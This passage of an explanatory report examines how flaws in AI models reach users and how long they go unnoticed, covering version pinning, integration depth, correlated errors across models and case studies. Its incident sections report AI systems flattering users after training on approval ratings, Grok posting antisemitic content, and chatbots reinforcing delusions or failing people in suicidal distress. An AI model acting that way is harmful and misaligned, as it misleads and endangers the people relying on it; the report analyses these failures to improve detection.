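Settings can also change between models. By default, GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level, while GPT-5.1 did no extra reasoning. A developer who relied on the default and changed only the model name would have got less reasoning from the newer model. Some newer models also reject settings that older ones accepted, so changing the name may not be enough to restore a service after its model is retired.

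### Testing an update before accepting it

Chishti and colleagues propose treating a new model version like any other software component that could break an application. The developer first writes down what the application needs, such as output in a valid format or code with no security faults. The developer then groups tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause and scores each group separately, so that better writing can't make up for a billing error. An automatic check holds back the new version if any group scores below the required minimum.

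Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code remained fairly stable between versions, but structured data often came back in a different form. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the serving system, but with so few runs, random variation could also explain it.

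Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, proposes a minimum set of tests for developers to repeat whenever they change a model or its instructions. The set would contain at least 100 examples, and developers would record the exact model version with each result. Commey also shows that an attempted repair can cause a new fault. In one experiment, Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, passed 26 of 30 tests that required it to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them correctly. It passed only 9 after Commey added general rules to the prompt. More precise instructions about the output format improved a different task, data extraction. A developer who checked only that task would have missed the damage to the other.

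Both methods work best for faults that appear often. By the rule of three, a system that passes 100 tests could still fail up to 3% of the time, so smaller developers depend on the provider and on reports from other users to find rare flaws.

To test a new model before adopting it, a developer also needs to pin the application to a specific version. If the application uses an alias, the new model may already be answering customers when the tests begin, and the developer can only detect the damage and switch to another model. Developers have the same problem with changes to the serving system, which affect pinned applications too.

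Many developers have no such tests. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mentioned them, although 11% of the code changes contained something that looked like a check. Developers who discover a retirement only when their application fails have little time to write tests. Google Cloud's *model versions* gives them a short procedure: switch to the recommended replacement, test the most important functions and release the change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises developers to test replacements well before the retirement date.

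### A bad update, a repair and a retirement

Suppose that of 1,000 applications with equal traffic, 550 use an alias, 400 have pinned an old version without the flaw, and 50 pin the new version as soon as it appears because they want its new abilities. The flaw in the new version causes one harmful answer per application per day.

The provider moves the alias on the day of release and needs four days to find the flaw, decide what to do and move the alias to a repaired version. The 50 applications that pinned the flawed version take another 30 days on average to switch. Six months after the release, the provider retires the old version.

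| Event | 550 on the alias | 400 pinned to the old version | 50 pinned to the flawed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update, four days | 2,200 harmful answers | None | 200 harmful answers |
| Repair | Flaw gone at once | No change | 1,500 more harmful answers over 30 days |
| Retirement of the old version | No change | 328 move late | No change |

Without pinning, all 1,000 applications would have received the flaw, and they would have given 4,000 harmful answers over the four days instead of 2,400. But the 50 applications that pinned the flawed version, 5% of the total, gave 1,700 of the episode's 3,900 harmful answers. They continued to give them after the fourth day, when the provider might have considered the incident over.

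The retirement figure depends on developers behaving as they did in Kim's data, with 82% of the 400 applications moving late. If 40% of those late moves are repairs, about 131 stop working properly. If the 8% rate also held, around 32 of the 400 would fail silently.

If instead the old version has the flaw and the new one corrects it, the 550 applications on the alias lose the flaw on the first day. The 400 that pinned the old version keep it. If nobody tells them about the flaw and none of them switch before the version is retired 180 days later, they give 72,000 harmful answers. In the first case, pinning prevented only 1,600 harmful answers, so these applications would have to avoid 45 such updates to offset one old flaw.

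The provider could shorten the wait by retiring the old version early. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring its generally available models, but it may give less when there are safety concerns. Early retirement would stop the harmful answers at once but also cut off every application whose owner had not prepared a replacement.

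## Whether the number of users or the depth of integration matters more

The earlier example treated all 1,000 applications alike, but one may only suggest recipes while another decides whether an insurer pays thousands of claims. Comparing them requires looking at both reach and integration depth. Reach is the number of people who use a model directly, for example through a chatbot. Integration depth is how far other software and organisations rely on a model's output without a person checking it first.

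One argument that the number of users matters more is that most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have no colleague or test to catch a bad answer, while a company that builds a model into its business has engineers and lawyers with good reasons to look for faults. On this view, the harm from a flaw would be roughly proportional to the size of the product's audience.

Someone who thinks depth matters more can reply that a person may read a strange answer and ignore it, while a program will usually act on it. One automated action can also affect many people who have never used AI. A model with a few hundred corporate customers could therefore do more damage than a popular chatbot.

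### Adding depth to the estimate

The earlier formula gives the expected number of harmful outputs. Two more factors turn it into a number of people:

**people affected = harmful outputs × share acted on × people affected by each action**

The share of faulty outputs acted on includes those that nobody checks and those that a checker misses. If staff check half of all outputs and catch 80% of the faults in them, the share is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 60%.

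Suppose a chatbot and a payment company's fraud filter use models with the same failure rate. The filter's model adjusts the rules for blocking suspicious payments, and each adjustment applies to all 500,000 cardholders at one bank. The chatbot handles as many messages as ChatGPT did in mid-2025, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Chatbot | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 2.5 billion | 100,000 |
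| Failure rate | one per million | one per million |
| Expected failures in four days | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Share acted on | 10% | 100% |
| People affected by each action | 1 | 500,000 |
| Expected number of people affected | 1,000 | 200,000 |

The filter produces 25,000 times fewer outputs but affects 200 times as many people on average. A blocked card is usually less serious than bad medical advice, so the filter is not necessarily 200 times as harmful.

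The two systems also differ in when the harm occurs, which the average doesn't show. The chatbot harms about 250 people every day. The filter has a 67% chance of harming nobody in the four days, but if it fails, it affects at least half a million people at once. Withdrawing the chatbot after two days instead of four would reliably halve the harm. Withdrawing the filter after two days would reduce the chance of an incident from 33% to 18%, but any incident would be just as large.

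If people checked every adjustment and caught 95% of the faults, the number of people the filter would be expected to harm would fall from 200,000 to 10,000. But if each check took a minute, the company would need about 200 full-time staff for the checks alone, so it might understandably decide against them.

### How much work businesses delegate

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's customers divide work between people and models, using a Claude model to classify anonymised transcripts from August 2025. They counted a transcript as automation if the user handed over a whole task, perhaps with some feedback, and as augmentation if the user worked through the task with the model, learned from the model or asked it to check something.

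Of the transcripts from Anthropic's API, 77% showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. Conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, were split almost evenly between the two. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of task types in the API data, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

These figures measure delegation but don't show whether users check the results. A lawyer may ask for a summary of a contract in a single request, then compare every line with the original after the transcript ends. The data also leave out companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The classification is somewhat uncertain too. When Appel and colleagues repeated it for Claude.ai with an older model, the share of automation fell from 49% to 45%.

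In November 2025, API use was still mostly automated, and office and administrative work had risen three percentage points to 13% of API use (Anthropic, 2026). But in March, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. Companies may have become more cautious, but the fall may also reflect a change in the traffic. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sample, and it splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks.

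Sales work and trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months. The sales work included researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the trading included programs that monitor markets and propose investments. A trader can still reject a proposal, so even for trading the data don't show how often a model's output leads directly to a purchase.

Individual users also delegate more when they use agents. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced a blog post or article in its chat products, the median conversation had 13 rounds. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Someone who uses an agent this way has many fewer chances to notice a mistake than someone working through a conversation.

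Programming is the largest use of Anthropic's API. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API transcripts in August 2025 and 46% in November, when fixing software errors alone accounted for one in ten. A security fault in this code would affect everyone who ran the program, but the data don't show how much of the code went into use or how carefully people reviewed it first.

Traffic figures such as OpenAI's token count are an even poorer measure of integration depth, because a million tokens could be an unread novel or the instructions for a bank's payment system.

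### How many businesses use AI

A US Census Bureau survey cited by Appel and colleagues found that 9.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. About a quarter of firms in the information sector used it, roughly ten times the share in hotels and restaurants. The survey covered only AI use in the previous two weeks, and the figures are now more than a year old.

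A count of firms gives a café with five employees the same weight as a hospital group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 firms have five employees each and 100 have 500 each. If 47 of the small firms and 50 of the large ones use AI, they make up 9.7% of firms but employ 46% of all workers. The share of workers at firms that use AI is therefore a better guide to how much of the economy a flaw could disrupt. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 40% of American employees reported using AI at work, but some of them will have used it without their employer's involvement, so this is a slightly different measure.

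More recent data show how far AI has spread within particular jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI. But no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and most had rates below 50%.

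If a model failed, many people would therefore still know how to do the same work without it. Bick and colleagues also found low use in some work that involves care or safety, and they suggest that responsibility and liability may be limiting it. Both findings make a general breakdown less likely. But workers may not know that their company's software uses a model, so a survey of workers will miss some of the deepest integration. One firm can also depend heavily on a model even if most of its competitors do not.

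### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty software update in July 2024 shows how much damage a product with a small share of the market can do. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent a file with faulty data, which a bug in the program that checks these files had let through, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file made Falcon try to read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows.

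Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the most trusted part of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code there cannot restart after a failure the way an ordinary application can. One bad file was therefore enough to stop the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same interval, citing the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In that time, the file affected about 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. ChatGPT has about 140 times as many weekly users as there were affected computers. The outage had wide effects because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical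 services.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals using internet scans set up to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions immediately after CrowdStrike's update. At least 239 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The researchers could not tell whether staff found ways around the failures or whether patients came to harm. They studied only hospitals that used records software from one supplier, Epic.

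Technicians had to repair each crashed computer by hand because withdrawing the file did not restart it. About 58% of the hospital services in one set of scans recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online had returned to about 99% of its previous level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

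Some customers suffered much more than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United cancelled nearly 1,500 (Fortune, 2024). In a company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million, mostly on passengers and crews, but saved $50 million on fuel. These figures add up to a loss of $500 million, though Delta had a reason to count every cost because it was seeking compensation from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Still, the difference in cancellations suggests that the damage depended heavily on how quickly each airline could recover, as well as on the fault itself.

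CrowdStrike already had some of the protections that AI providers use. It released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the threat files went out at once to every customer on version 7.11 or later, including those who had chosen to stay behind. A pinned AI model leaves a similar gap, because the provider can still change the system that serves it.

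The company had also been reassured because four previous files of the same type had worked without trouble. But even if half of all such files crashed computers, there would be a 6% chance of four good ones in a row. CrowdStrike promised to send future files to a small group first. If it had sent the faulty file to only 1% of the affected computers first, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

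The comparison between CrowdStrike and AI has limits. An AI provider can usually replace a faulty model in its own data centres, without repairing its customers' computers. The CrowdStrike fault was also obvious, since computers crashed as soon as they loaded the file. A model that wrongly approves one insurance claim in 10,000 doesn't crash anything, so the errors may continue unnoticed for months.

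The closest AI equivalent would be a model that suddenly stopped answering, or an agent that had permission to change many computers and made the same bad change on all of them. The damage would depend on what customers had connected to the model and whether they could work without it.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A company can reduce its dependence on one provider by using several models, either as substitutes or to check each other. That helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

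*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who choose from the same applicants. Each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. Using the algorithm can be in each employer's interest even though they would hire better people overall if both relied on their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the second employer to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, without the benefit of an independent opinion about the remaining applicants.

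Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked at the effect on individuals in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If they use the same system, all three will wrongly reject one in ten, even though no employer has become less accurate. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often than chance would predict.

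Language models from different companies also share errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that the models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on a much larger scale. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

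Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some pairs agreed almost every time both were wrong. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too. The 60% also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 5%. With 60% agreement, they would give the same wrong answer to 3% of all questions, so a program that accepted an answer only when both agreed would let through 3% wrong answers, compared with 10% for one model alone. If the models'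 errors were independent and their wrong choices random, the program would let through only 0.3%.

The same problem makes one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A company that relied on such a check would underestimate one term in the formula, the share of harmful outputs that led to action.

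Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer used a model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked one of the available language models at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none.

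Some of that exclusion is justified, since some applicants are poorly suited to the job and good human recruiters would also agree to reject them. Shared rankings can even help applicants on average. Peng and Garg, two of the researchers, argued in earlier work that employers with the same preferences make offers to the same people, who can then choose the job they like best, while the total number of people hired stays about the same. But this doesn't help an applicant whom every employer rejects because of the same error.

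The models in these tests are at least a year and a half old. If more accurate models still tend to share more errors, today's better models may be less useful for checking one another than one would expect of models from different companies.

### Which harms follow reach and which follow depth

The harm from bad advice and persuasion depends mostly on how many conversations a model has, because it can only flatter people or talk them out of seeing a doctor one conversation at a time. The seriousness of the subject also matters, so a companion app for lonely teenagers could do more harm with a million users than a spelling assistant with a hundred million. Deep integration can also extend persuasion to people who don't use the model themselves, for example when a company has it write and send sales emails.

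When users abuse a model, the harm depends less closely on how many people use it. A larger audience makes it more likely that somebody will find a gap in the safeguards and share how to exploit it, but the victims may never have used the product, as with the sexualised images that people made of others with xAI's chatbot Grok. For the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking, a few skilled users could do more harm than millions of ordinary ones, so Anthropic had reason to restrict Mythos Preview even though it would have had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

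The harm from an outage depends almost entirely on the depth of integration. When a chatbot stops working, most people can wait or do the task themselves, but a hospital that has connected its records to the same model may have no quick alternative. Depth also matters more for insecure code, because the harm depends on where the code runs. A fault that might affect nobody in a hobby project can expose thousands of companies if it is in a widely used software library.

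The harm from wrong automated decisions depends on how many decisions a system makes and whether the people affected can get a different answer elsewhere. A flawed model at one small lender does little harm if other lenders judge applicants independently. If all lenders use models with the same flaw, an applicant may be unable to borrow at all, even though no single lender has many customers.

The number of users is a better guide to everyday harm, while the depth of integration is a better guide to the largest single incidents. Depth is also much harder to measure. A provider can count its users and requests, but it usually can't see whether a customer's software acted on an answer directly or a person checked it first.

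## How long a flaw goes unnoticed

Providers notice some faults within minutes. On 22 September 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC, and Anthropic posted a public notice at 00:57 (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). In June, when about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models were failing, Anthropic posted a notice in six minutes (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). A failed request returns an error code that a program can count, and errors are rare on a normal day, so a rise is easy to notice. The same program would count a flattering or false answer as a success, so someone has to find that kind of flaw another way, which has taken from a few hours to more than a year.

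### Hours: Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The end would have been at about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern), which fits the account in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that Grok began to disown its earlier posts around then.

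xAI first noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. If that means some time between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took between seven and 13 hours, and xAI needed another three to nine hours to stop the posts. Its engineers then reran the system with parts of the instructions changed and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok followed these instructions by adding more.

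The flaw may have been active for longer than 16 hours. On 6 July, xAI added a separate line to Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line on the night of 8 July, according to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. xAI didn't include it among the three lines it blamed, and may have removed it only as a precaution. But if the line contributed, part of the flaw was in place about a day before the update.

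Anyone could have read the new line in Grok's instructions in advance. xAI had promised in May to publish the instructions, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. The Verge reported the new wording on 7 July, a day before the worst posts. Outsiders could see the change but could only guess at its effect until Grok began to post, when everyone on X could see and copy the results. If Grok had given the same answers in private conversations, xAI would have had to wait for complaints from the users who received them, some of whom had been trying to provoke it.

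### Days: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Besides flattering users, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

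Detection therefore took about three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If they sent as many messages each as users did a few months later, ChatGPT received about 1.8 billion messages a day. At that rate, users would have sent about 3.6 billion messages in the two days between the end of the rollout and the new system prompt, though some went to other models. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident gives a failure rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate from this how many answers were harmful.

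Here too, part of the flaw probably predated the update that OpenAI withdrew. Altman wrote on X that Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too flattering. The version that OpenAI restored still had the problem, since GPT-5 later gave flattering replies less than half as often on OpenAI's tests.

The flaw began in training, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and in some cases memory made the flattery worse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

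Several kinds of test failed to stop the update. It did well on the offline tests, which put a fixed set of questions to the model before release and covered areas such as mathematics, programming and general helpfulness. The A/B test results also looked good, but OpenAI judged them partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped to produce the flaw. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a test as well, so testing the update on ten times as many people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

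The A/B test also favored responses that made a good first impression. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and regret the praise only after spending money on the plan.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, came closest to catching the flaw. Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good test results, and it released the update. It has since promised to block a release over such doubts even when the A/B test looks good. That may be a sensible rule, but testers presumably have vague doubts about many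 updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has to decide which doubts justify a delay before it knows which updates are harmful.

### Weeks: Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Claude's users complained for about a month before Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its serving systems. The table gives the dates for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Entered service | Corrected | Effect |
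|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout finished by 16 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word |

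The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests between servers, which sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 unrelated requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The system tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a few users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share never rose above 0.18%.

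The word-selection fault had a longer history. Before choosing each word, the serving software makes a shortlist of likely words. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on Google's chips the software occasionally left out the most likely word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Whether this bug appeared depended on factors such as how many requests the chip was handling together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

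Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their first reports from ordinary grumbling and did not investigate until late that month. By then, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected Anthropic of secretly reducing quality to cope with demand, which the company denied. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, and on the 9th it announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September, it announced that it had identified all the causes, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). The routing fault therefore went unrecognised for roughly four weeks. The corrupted output affected the Opus models for only 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025).

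Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then releases it to a small group first. None of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still get full marks on a test that scored only the final result. The scores also varied a good deal from run to run. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not sent them in as feedback, so the engineers missed many of the bad answers. Anthropic also had no routine way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but nobody connected the two at first.

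Some of the delay was avoidable. A simple program can find Thai letters in an answer to an English question, and Anthropic added such a check after the incident. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output for someone to read. Hearn had seen only what Anthropic published, but his criticism is reasonable because the company had known since December that this part of the code could drop the most likely word.

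Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but three problems with Claude Code still reached users in the spring of 2026. One was a caching bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning. It passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. The bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, which seemed unrelated to the forgetfulness. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

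Better models may help find such bugs. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code, it found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But engineers already knew that these changes contained a bug. A model that finds one known bug may also raise hundreds of false alarms in everyday work, and Anthropic gave no figure for those.

### Months: a habit that outlived its model

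A developer can also notice a pattern early and take months to treat it as a fault. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was too familiar with users, according to its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to check for those words too. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem alarming, so OpenAI found the cause only after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and mentions of goblins rose again.

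Grouping the answers by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT revealed the source. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those mentions, so its answers used the word about 78 times as often as the rest. One of the reward signals used to train that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The mentions then spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused text from its models as training examples.

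By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the same habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress it. This habit was harmless, and a program could detect it by counting a word. A tendency to give slightly worse advice to one group of users could spread between models in the same way, and it would be harder to detect because it isn't tied to a particular word.

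### More than a year: users in mental distress

Harm to people in mental distress came to light slowly, through press reports, lawsuits and tests. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. Later that year, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He offered this as a hypothesis and did not describe any patients.

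In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a harmful attachment. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided her claim.

Reports about ChatGPT became frequent in 2025. Rolling Stone in May and The New York Times in June described people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with it. On 4 August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Three weeks later, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to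 seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November.

Measurements also came late. In April 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues published tests in which chatbots often responded badly to invented messages from people with delusions or suicidal thoughts. That August, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but the three chatbots did not clearly distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. In October 2025, almost three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published estimates of how many of the chatbot's users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

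OpenAI's admission and the independent tests show that chatbots sometimes responded badly to people in distress, but the claim that a chatbot caused any particular death remains an allegation in the lawsuits.

Nearly 15 months passed between the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and OpenAI's acknowledgement in August 2025. The true detection time may be shorter, because later updates may have made the behaviour worse and OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance before the April 2025 update, though it did not yet test for it before releases. Its public statements can't show when its staff first understood the danger.

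One reason for the delay is that short tests could miss the fault. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. McBain and colleagues collected 9,000 answers, but each was a reply to a single question, so even a perfect result would not have shown what ChatGPT would say after several hours of conversation.

### Flaws that draw few complaints

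A user can judge flattery or forgetfulness from the conversation alone. Wrong facts are harder to spot, because people usually ask about things they don't know. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a drug, they have no reason to complain at the time, and if they fall ill, they may blame the drug. Someone may even press the thumbs-up button when a chatbot confirms their delusion. Their family may see the harm weeks later, but the provider has no record of it unless the family writes in or sues.

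People who benefit from a flaw have a reason to hide it. If a safeguard fails and a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the user has what they asked for and little reason to report it. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how serious a flaw is, so a developer has to search deliberately for some of the worst ones.

To search for a flaw, a developer needs a measure that changes when the flaw appears. OpenAI could look back through earlier answers and see when mentions of goblins began to increase, but only after someone had thought to count them. Stored conversations let a developer find out when a flaw began, but strict privacy rules, like those that slowed Anthropic, limit this kind of search. A company that gave its engineers free access to every conversation would find some flaws sooner, but it would also expose what people had told a chatbot in confidence.

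### Separating a rise in complaints from noise

Even when users do complain, some of them were complaining before the flaw appeared. Imagine that users object to 0.10% of answers from a sound model and 0.12% from a flawed one. To be fairly sure that the difference is real, a developer has to compare a large number of answers from each. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

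*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complaint rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models were equally good, the comparison would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the comparison would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.0010 and 0.0012, the middle part of the formula is about 0.0022 and the last part is 0.00000004, so each group needs about 430,000 interactions.

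ChatGPT received that many messages in about 15 seconds in mid-2025. If OpenAI tested a new version on 1% of users, it would have enough messages in 25 minutes. A company whose application handled 10,000 requests a day would need 43 days, and the flawed model would be in use the whole time.

The calculation underestimates the interactions needed because it assumes that complaints are independent and that the developer tracks only one measure. An annoyed user may object to several answers in a row. If complaints always came in batches of five, the developer would need about five times as many interactions, or 2.2 million per group. A large provider also tracks many measures. If it checked 1,000 of them every day at the 5% level, it would get about 50 false alarms a day from a model with nothing wrong. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, it would need a much stricter limit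 for each measure, which would raise the number of interactions to about 1.3 million per group.

The complaint rate also changes with the day of the week, the news and the mix of users, and more data doesn't remove this variation. If the rate normally moves between 0.08% and 0.12% from one day to the next, a rate of 0.12% after an update doesn't show that the update caused a flaw, even if it is based on a billion messages. A developer can avoid this problem with an A/B test, because these factors affect both groups alike. After a full release, no users remain on the old version for comparison. A staged rollout that keeps some users on the old version for a few days therefore also helps to detect a flaw.

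### Tracing complaints to their cause

Faults that affect only a small share of traffic are much harder to detect in the overall complaint rate. The table shows a hypothetical fault that doubles the complaint rate for the requests it affects, from 0.10% to 0.20%. The two smaller shares are the shares of traffic affected by Anthropic's routing fault at its start and at its peak.

| Share of requests affected | Complaint rate across all requests | Interactions needed in each group |
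|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% | about 23,500 |
| 16% | 0.116% | about 660,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.1008% | about 246 million |

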